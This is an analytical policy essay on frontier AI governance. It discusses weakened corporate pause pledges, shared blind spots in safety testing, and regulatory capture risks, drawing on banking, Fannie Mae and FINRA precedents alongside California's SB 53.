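The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. In December 2025, METR had found conditions for halting development in all four companies' policies. One reviewer for the institute's index blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". But OpenAI added its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so Anthropic did not start the trend. Google's and Meta's current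 versions appeared in April 2026, six or seven weeks after Anthropic's rewrite. The two companies may have copied Anthropic or responded to the same competition.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* said it would be good for other companies to adopt Anthropic's new public risk reports, but warned that they might use the rewrite of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still argued that it is better for a company to admit its limits than to maintain promises it would not follow.

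Making safety promises conditional on what other developers do seems right for a single company, but it can leave the group without a dependable standard. If every developer is strict only when the others are, they could all stay strict or all stay lax. A rule that applied to every developer regardless of what the others did would remove this problem. Anthropic's policy suggests having third parties judge whether each developer's safety case is good enough, but SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to do this.

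Companies can also do more than they promise. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's voluntary steps alongside proposals for legislation. In early December it was too soon to know whether other developers would follow.

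### Ten firms with the same blind spot

Even when developers converge on a careful practice, they may all miss the same danger. Suppose ten developers test their models for a hazard, and each test misses it half the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If they all use the same test and it gives them all the same result, the chance is 50%. Several developers may also share one test while others use their own:

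| Different tests among the ten developers | Chance that all ten miss the hazard |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

Even if developers use different tests, each test still misses the hazard half the time. With ten independent tests, the chance that at least one developer misses it is 99.9%, compared with 50% if they all use the same test. If a single unsafe release could cause a catastrophe, variety helps only when the developers that find the hazard warn the others in time and the others act on the warning.

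A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring each developer to run a common test and one of its own design. In this example, if all the tests' errors were independent, the chance that all ten developers missed the hazard would fall to about 0.05%. The chance that at least one missed it would stay at about 50%, and any given developer would have a 25% chance of missing it. This would require roughly twice as much testing.

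Frontier developers already share some gaps in their safety testing. None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had tested its reviewed flagship model in human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. Almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

Limited coverage of internal use is another shared weakness. Anthropic's and OpenAI's legal frameworks mainly cover released models, and cover only some internal uses. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This gap already mattered in the Hugging Face hack.

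A chemical plant can miss a hazard too, but the harm is usually confined to its workers and neighbours. Thousands of plants may make the same mistake if they use the same consultants or method of hazard analysis, but the mistake is then easier to find because so many plants share it. If a shared flaw gave each of 11,740 plants a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident, there would be about 12 accidents a year, the first after about a month on average. Investigators could then warn the other plants.

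At the same rate per firm, ten developers would have one accident in a hundred years. A flaw in an AI model might show up much sooner, because millions of people use the leading models every day and some would probably notice small failures. But a flaw could also stay hidden until someone used the model to help build a weapon, and by then every developer that relied on the same test might have released a model with the same flaw.

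## Whether a small regulated group makes capture more likely

If all ten developers relied on the same flawed test, a regulator could insist on a different one, but it might not if its staff had come to see safety the way the developers do. Economists have long argued that an industry captures its regulator most easily when it has a few rich members. Records from mortgage finance, banking and AI support the narrower conclusion that a small group can try to influence its regulator more cheaply, but its success depends heavily on who controls the regulator's budget and where else the regulator can find expertise.

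### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as an outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) defines it in much the same way. A lenient decision that officials reach on their own is therefore not capture, even if it is a mistake, and neither is a sensible rule that a company won by lobbying.

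A regulator can agree with a company without having been captured by it. California's Office of Emergency Services decided that the Hugging Face hack was not reportable, which suited OpenAI. But Arnold and Llerena had already read the statute similarly from outside government, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI influenced the office.

The public interest is harder to define. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation should achieve, their answers included 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. The frontier AI laws have a narrower purpose, which makes the test easier to apply. A change is against the public interest if it makes a catastrophe more likely, or makes officials less able to foresee one, without a benefit that outweighs the loss.

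Influence can be material, cultural or informational. Material influence works through money and jobs, as when an examiner goes easy on a bank that might hire her. Cultural influence needs no reward, since officials who spend years with a company's staff may adopt their outlook or avoid decisions that would spoil a good working relationship. Informational influence arises when officials depend on a company for facts and cannot assess them sceptically.

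Companies can also persuade legislators to remove a duty before a law passes, or persuade the regulator not to enforce it afterwards. Changes made by legislators usually leave a public record of amendments, while a regulator may be persuaded in a meeting that nobody records. Both stages need checking, because an honest regulator can do little for the public if the legislature has already removed the duties that mattered.

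### The argument from small numbers

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups find it easier to act together because each member keeps a larger share of what the group wins. George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulation in 1971. Suppose weakening a rule would save an industry $100 million a year, and the campaign to weaken it would cost $5 million.

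| | Ten equal developers | 11,740 equal plants |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving for each | $10 million | About $8,500 |
| Cost to each if all share the campaign | $500,000 | About $430 |
| Would one pay for the whole campaign alone? | Yes | No |

Any one of the ten developers would profit from the lobbying campaign even if it paid the full cost, while each of the thousands of plants would be tempted to let the others pay. The public is worse placed to organize than either group. If the rule is worth $100 million a year to 340 million Americans, each of them has about 30 cents a year at stake.

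Real plants vary in size, though. An owner due 6% of the savings would gain $6 million and could pay for the whole campaign itself, so an industry with thousands of plants and a few very large owners may behave like a small group. Large industries can also lobby through trade associations, which collect dues for many purposes at once.

Business associations led the recorded opposition to SB 53. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. These groups represent many companies that have never trained a frontier model, so their opposition is a poor example of a few developers acting alone.

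How much a firm stands to gain from capturing its regulator depends on the firm's size and the regulator's power, not on how many firms are regulated. A developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue has much more to protect than the owner of a refrigerated warehouse. Even so, it would gain little by capturing an office whose law carries a maximum penalty of $1 million, but a great deal by capturing an agency that could delay its next model. Giving each developer a dedicated team of supervisors with that power would therefore increase the developer's reward for influencing its supervisors.

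*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and regulators know much less than the firms. Frontier AI fits that description. But a regulator of a hundred developers would also know much less than the firms if those developers employed nearly all the specialists, so this gap depends more on where the experts work than on the number of firms.

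Under approval regulation, a firm must test a product and then get permission to sell it, as drug companies do. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) suggest in *An FDA for AI?* that this may work better in an industry with few firms, because the regulator can more easily see who is developing and testing what. They add that nobody has proved it.

Even a profitable drug company has a strong reason to behave well, because it will need the regulator's approval for its next product. Repeated dealings can therefore make the firm and the regulator depend on each other. The state AI offices lack this leverage because they do not approve models.

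A competitor may tell the regulator when a company's claims are false. For example, if one developer says that nobody can run a certain test, another that already runs it can tell the regulator so. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) argues that some developer will always gain from strict enforcement of a given rule, because each rule costs some companies more than others.

Rivalry between developers protects the public better against favouritism than against leniency. If a testing rule costs one developer $50 million and its rival $10 million, the rival may want the regulator to enforce it. But if the rule costs each of them $50 million and gives neither an advantage, both may prefer a regulator that ignores it.

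Disagreement among developers and press attention may both make capture less likely. Developers do not all want the same law. Anthropic supported SB 53 while the trade associations fought it, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over whether a federal evaluator should be able to block a release. Famous companies also attract more reporters than ammonia warehouses do. But reporters can see a published framework much more easily than a confidential summary of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and the case of Fannie Mae, one of America's largest companies, shows that fame gives limited protection against capture.

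### A regulator for two companies

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans, which lets lenders make more loans. From 1992 they had their own safety regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO). Government Executive's *Pressing the Regulators* (2011) reports that the two companies disclosed $164 million in lobbying expenses from 1999 to 2008, or about $8 million a year each. Mel Martinez, a former housing secretary, recalled a "whole army of lobbyists" passing through his office.

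Some of Fannie Mae's lobbyists worked against its regulator, OFHEO. After investigating for more than two years, OFHEO (2006) reported that Fannie Mae's managers had manipulated the company's accounts to earn bonuses. It estimated that the company had overstated its income and capital by $10.6 billion.

OFHEO also found that Fannie Mae's senior managers had tried to disrupt its examination. They told lobbyists to use their contacts in Congress to have the housing department's inspector general investigate OFHEO. They also wanted a spending bill to cut OFHEO's budget until it had a new director. According to CFO (2006), the inspector general opened one inquiry after receiving a senator's letter that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had apparently drafted.

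OFHEO was a party to this dispute and was asking Congress for more power, so it had a reason to describe Fannie Mae harshly. But its account is specific, and Fannie Mae agreed to pay about $400 million to settle the case.

The episode does not show that OFHEO's examiners were serving Fannie Mae, since they finished and published their investigation. The companies' influence over Congress may have done more damage. The Center for Public Integrity points out that OFHEO, unlike the bank regulators, needed Congress to approve its budget. In 2006 OFHEO was still asking for independence from the yearly budget process and for powers like those of a bank regulator, including more flexibility in setting capital requirements and authority to limit the companies' holdings.

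Congress created a stronger regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in July 2008, less than six weeks before the government took control of both companies. By 2011, Government Executive put the cost to taxpayers at about $150 billion.

This looks like capture at the lawmaking stage. The weak regulator hurt the public, and the companies had spent heavily to influence the people who kept it weak. But it is unclear how much the lobbying mattered, because presidents of both parties wanted more people to own homes, and many legislators might have protected the companies anyway.

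The case of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also can't show how much the small number of firms contributed to capture, because Congress had given the two companies a special role in the housing market, and they had privileges to defend that ordinary companies lack. Their regulator, OFHEO, depended on a yearly vote for its funding, which is easier to compare with AI. California's staff positions for SB 53 depend on the state budget, while New York requires developers to pay for the office that oversees them.

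GAO also counts funding by regulated firms as a capture risk, because an agency may hesitate to offend the firms that fund it. Fannie Mae's record suggests that a compulsory fee is safer than a yearly vote on the agency's budget, provided no company can lower its fee by complaining. If ten developers share the cost, one might pay a large part of it. The office should therefore be able to collect the shortfall from the others if that company leaves the state.

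### Examiners who leave for banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 720 examiners for the 20 banks in its large-bank programme in March 2018, or about 36 per bank. The Government Accountability Office examined how well the agency protected these examiners from the banks' influence. It found that teams did not have to record the internal discussions behind important decisions and had to delete drafts of key documents. If a manager dropped a criticism after a call from the bank, the files might not show why.

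Between 2015 and 2017, 86 OCC employees reported leaving for a bank or a related company. Of these, 59 had heard about the job through personal connections or from the bank's own officials. When an employee joins a bank they recently examined, an examiner assigned to another bank is supposed to recheck their work. The OCC completed 16 of these reviews in the three years, one of which found a possible ethics violation. GAO also found three departures that the OCC had not reviewed, even though the employees had worked on matters involving their new employer within the previous year.

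Sixteen reviews, one of which found a possible violation, are too few to estimate precisely how common the problem is. If the reviewed cases were typical, the true rate could be from below 1% to about 30%. The reviewers may also have missed favours that left no trace in the files. GAO's evidence shows that banks had many opportunities to influence examiners, but not that any bank changed a particular decision against the public interest.

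Close contact does not always make supervisors lenient. In Hirtle and colleagues' study, closely watched banks did better than the others, whereas they should have done worse if close contact usually led to capture. However, the study left out the very largest banks, which have the most to offer an examiner.

The OCC judged its risk of capture narrowly, by the tone of its press coverage and by how often examiners rotated between banks. It agreed with only one of GAO's nine recommendations at first, but GAO later recorded that it had carried out seven. As of October 2024, the OCC still did not require managers to check for conflicts of interest when they assigned staff to an examination.

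GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) found a related weakness at the Federal Reserve, which had not finished its system for managing risks such as capture. So two regulators that had few large firms to oversee, plenty of staff and strong powers both neglected the problem.

### Have AI companies captured anyone yet?

Wei and colleagues held their 17 expert interviews in January and February 2024, before any of the three state laws existed. They did not approach employees of companies developing general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about industry's influence. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and fewer worried about strict rules that kept out competitors.

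The experts most often described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider. It came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and deference to the companies' status in 7. These are informed opinions, and the study did not test whether any of this influence had changed a law.

Newer research has a similar limit. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news coverage of major AI events for evidence of corporate influence. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they identified 27 established patterns, and the methods resembled those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. A method that tobacco companies used to weaken a law may fail when an AI company tries it, so the catalogue is better evidence that AI companies try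 to influence regulation than that they succeed.

California's SB 53 provides better evidence because its legislative history records how the bill changed and why. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty and raised the revenue threshold. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also linked the weaker law to lobbying by the technology industry.

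There is therefore a good case for influence, but it is less clear that each change hurt the public. The audits would not have begun until 2030, and after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, legislators may have thought he would sign only a modest bill. If the alternative was no law, accepting the amendments was reasonable.

One amendment has a more visible drawback. It limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm, but the committee does not say which kinds. If loss of control was among them, the amendment is one reason that a law meant to warn officials about danger did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, one of the year's most important warnings.

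That amendment is the closest thing to capture in the record of the AI laws. It would count as capture if industry asked for it and the public got nothing worthwhile in return. The committee's summary is only general evidence that industry asked for it, because it does not link each change to a specific opponent.

New York's amended RAISE Act has lower fines than the $30 million given in older descriptions, and it lacks the compulsory audits they mention. A developer would want these changes, but a governor might also want amendments that brought the act close to California's, because they make the rules more uniform. Without evidence about who asked for the changes and why, they show only that the law moved in the industry's favour.

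Illinois, by contrast, enacted the audit requirement that California had dropped, with a start date two years earlier than California had planned. A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Whatever influence the industry had in 2025 did not settle how strict the rules would be.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that leading developers will use safety rules to burden smaller competitors. It borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's example of bootleggers and Baptists, who could both support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists from conviction. SB 53 had a similar coalition, with Anthropic supporting the bill alongside AI safety groups and labour organisations.

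The theory predicts a law that burdens newcomers most, but SB 53's planning duty and penalties apply only to large developers. Raising the revenue threshold eased the burden on newcomers further. A future law that required every start-up to pass expensive tests would fit R Street's warning much better.

Ball doubts that technology companies are especially interested in such rules, since they have rarely lobbied for them in recent decades. Ball also expects pressure from other groups. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies might want an AI regulator to protect their work from automation. A law limited to catastrophic risk gives these groups less to lobby for than a general AI regulator would.

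*Trust but Verify* lists 18 writers and advisers in its author notes, and at least three have changed jobs: Michael Chen went to California's Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball is now at OpenAI. Cuéllar had helped lead the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto.

All three finished their work on the report before they changed jobs. Chen joined the regulator from the University of Oxford, so his move gave it expertise it badly needed. The other two took knowledge of the state's thinking to companies the law covers, but neither left a state AI office. These moves show how small the pool of experts is and how easily jobs could become a source of influence, but not that anyone changed their advice to get one.

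### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should give supervisors wide discretion only where no other kind of regulation would work and the goal is important enough to justify the risk. Wills also recommends ways to reduce that risk, many borrowed from banking. There is little evidence that these safeguards work. GAO checked whether the OCC had such safeguards and followed them, but it did not measure whether they made examiners tougher.

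The examiner in charge of a large bank must move to another bank every five years. Team leaders have a weaker rule, and can stay at one bank for 20 years by spending ten on its credit risk and another ten on its asset management. The senior managers who oversee groups of banks do not have to rotate.

Five years would be a very long time to post a supervisor at one AI company, because these companies change so fast. But a supervisor who rotated more often would never learn how any one company works. Rotation also does little to prevent attachment to the industry as a whole, because someone who moved among ten developers for a decade would keep meeting the same people, some of whom would have changed companies too.

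After leaving the OCC, a senior bank examiner has a one-year cooling-off period before they can accept pay from any bank for which they had continuing responsibility during at least two of their last 12 months at the agency. They can still join a competitor immediately. With ten AI developers, a similar ban on joining one would leave nine others open to a former regulator.

Even a one-year ban on officials joining any developer might not change much. If an official earns $200,000 a year and a developer offers $1 million, moving immediately would bring in an extra $4 million over five years. Having to spend the first year in another job at $200,000 would reduce that gain by only a fifth, to $3.2 million. A longer ban would reduce it further, but could discourage specialists from joining the regulator.

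The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency once planned to move its staff out of the large banks' buildings to reduce the risk of capture. The agency's head, Joseph Otting, cancelled the plan as impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. AI supervisors would seldom need to be on site, so they could adopt this safeguard more easily than nuclear inspectors.

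In a horizontal review, officials examine one question across several firms at the same time. For example, they could compare how all ten developers isolate a model during a hacking test. This makes favouritism harder to hide, because the same reviewers would see that they had excused one company for something they criticised at another. The method suits a small industry because officials can include every firm instead of a sample. It would not reveal leniency towards all ten unless officials also compared them with a standard from outside the industry.

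When agencies' powers overlap, a company would have to influence several regulators to avoid scrutiny altogether. After the Hugging Face hack, state attorneys general demanded or preserved evidence that California's Office of Emergency Services had no power to collect. But a company can also turn one regulator against another, as Fannie Mae's lobbyists did. Overlap works best when each agency can investigate the companies and none can easily obstruct another's work.

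Outsiders cannot detect a lenient decision if they never learn of it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, but the state could still publish a log of its meetings with developers and briefly explain each decision that a reported event does not qualify as a critical safety incident. Neither would require disclosing trade secrets. The OCC now makes its examiners record why they left a proposed criticism out of their final letter to a bank, and a state AI office could copy that rule at almost no cost.

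In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the sociologist John Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups a formal role in regulation. A group would have the same information and the same right to sue as the regulator, and would take part in the regulator's negotiations with companies. A captured official would then have to hide any favour to a company from the group.

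Monitoring by a single group would be far more practical for AI developers than for chemical plants, because one well-funded group could follow ten companies but could not attend meetings about 11,740 plants. Access to secrets is the harder problem. The group might need to see how a developer protects its model weights or tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, so its staff would need security checks, and spies and recruiters could also target them.

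Someone must also choose which group gets the seat. R Street might regard an AI safety organisation as one of the Baptists, while a civil-rights group might care little about catastrophic risk. Ayres and Braithwaite would let other groups compete for the seat, so that a group that became too friendly with the companies could lose it. This would help only if several groups could afford to employ experts.

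Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a related arrangement in which working groups of government evaluators, outside experts and a rotating set of developers' employees would receive reports about dangerous abilities or security failures. The employees would have to recuse themselves from matters in which they had a conflict. No one has tried the system, but it addresses a practical problem that Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal leaves open, which is how the regulator can use the developers' experts without letting them judge their own employer.

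### Should the industry run its own regulator?

The most ambitious proposal would give developers a formal share of regulatory power. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Thomas suggested a similar body for frontier AI in April 2026. Google proposed its own version in June, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea in July. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for such a regulator, which would report to the SEC.

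The companies might welcome even a good regulator if it replaced the government's improvised export controls, so their support is not evidence of capture. The design still needs scrutiny because it would put the regulated firms inside the regulator.

Under Thomas's plan, the body's rules would have the force of law for every frontier developer. The body's staff would audit training and internal use as well as released models. A government supervisor would approve the rules, hear appeals and decide which developers the body covered. If the body failed to write a rule the supervisor had asked for, the supervisor could impose its own. Thomas gives the supervisor control of membership because existing members would have a reason to define membership to suit themselves.

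The money would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power. Thomas argues that this would dilute the influence of any single developer, but the effect would be smaller than it appears because Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among the largest sellers of computing power and are also developers or candidates for regulation. Setting a fixed minimum charge, as Thomas recommends, would protect the budget better than choosing who pays.

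Higher salaries could reduce the pull of industry jobs, because an official who already earned what AI developers pay would have less reason to please a future employer. Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark salary for good AI engineers. A private body could pay that more easily than a government agency could. A staff of 200 at that salary would cost $200 million a year, roughly 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue as of July 2026.

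Thomas's main defence against capture is a board with more independent members than industry members. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. If the industry governors voted together, they would need only two of the public governors to win a vote.

The industry would also help choose the independents. Under Thomas's plan, a candidate for an independent seat would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects, and the rule would stop a hostile government from filling the board with its allies. But it would also let developers reject anyone they expected to be strict. Letting the sitting independents choose, with a veto for the supervisor, would give the industry less control over who oversees it.

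FINRA oversees thousands of brokerage firms. If there were instead ten developers with one vote each, six of them acting together could decide every industry seat. Some developers also own stakes in others, as Google and Amazon do in Anthropic. Electing industry governors would stop one company from claiming a permanent seat, but it would not create the variety of interests that thousands of members bring.

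The plan relies heavily on the government supervisor. The supervisor would need enough expertise to recognise a weak rule and write a better one, and Thomas supports an industry-run body partly because government struggles to hire people with that expertise. Thomas would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that already tests advanced models. The president could remove the supervisor's leaders at will, so a developer that failed to persuade the board might still lobby the White House.

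Thomas acknowledges that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including higher pay, steady funding and faster rule-making, but thinks this is unlikely. Such an agency would give the public the expertise without giving developers votes on the board. Without one, an industry-run body with real audits and a capable supervisor could still check more than California's Office of Emergency Services can under SB 53. The supervisor would need the power to stop a release, just as the nuclear industry's own inspectors needed a federal regulator that could close the Peach Bottom plant.
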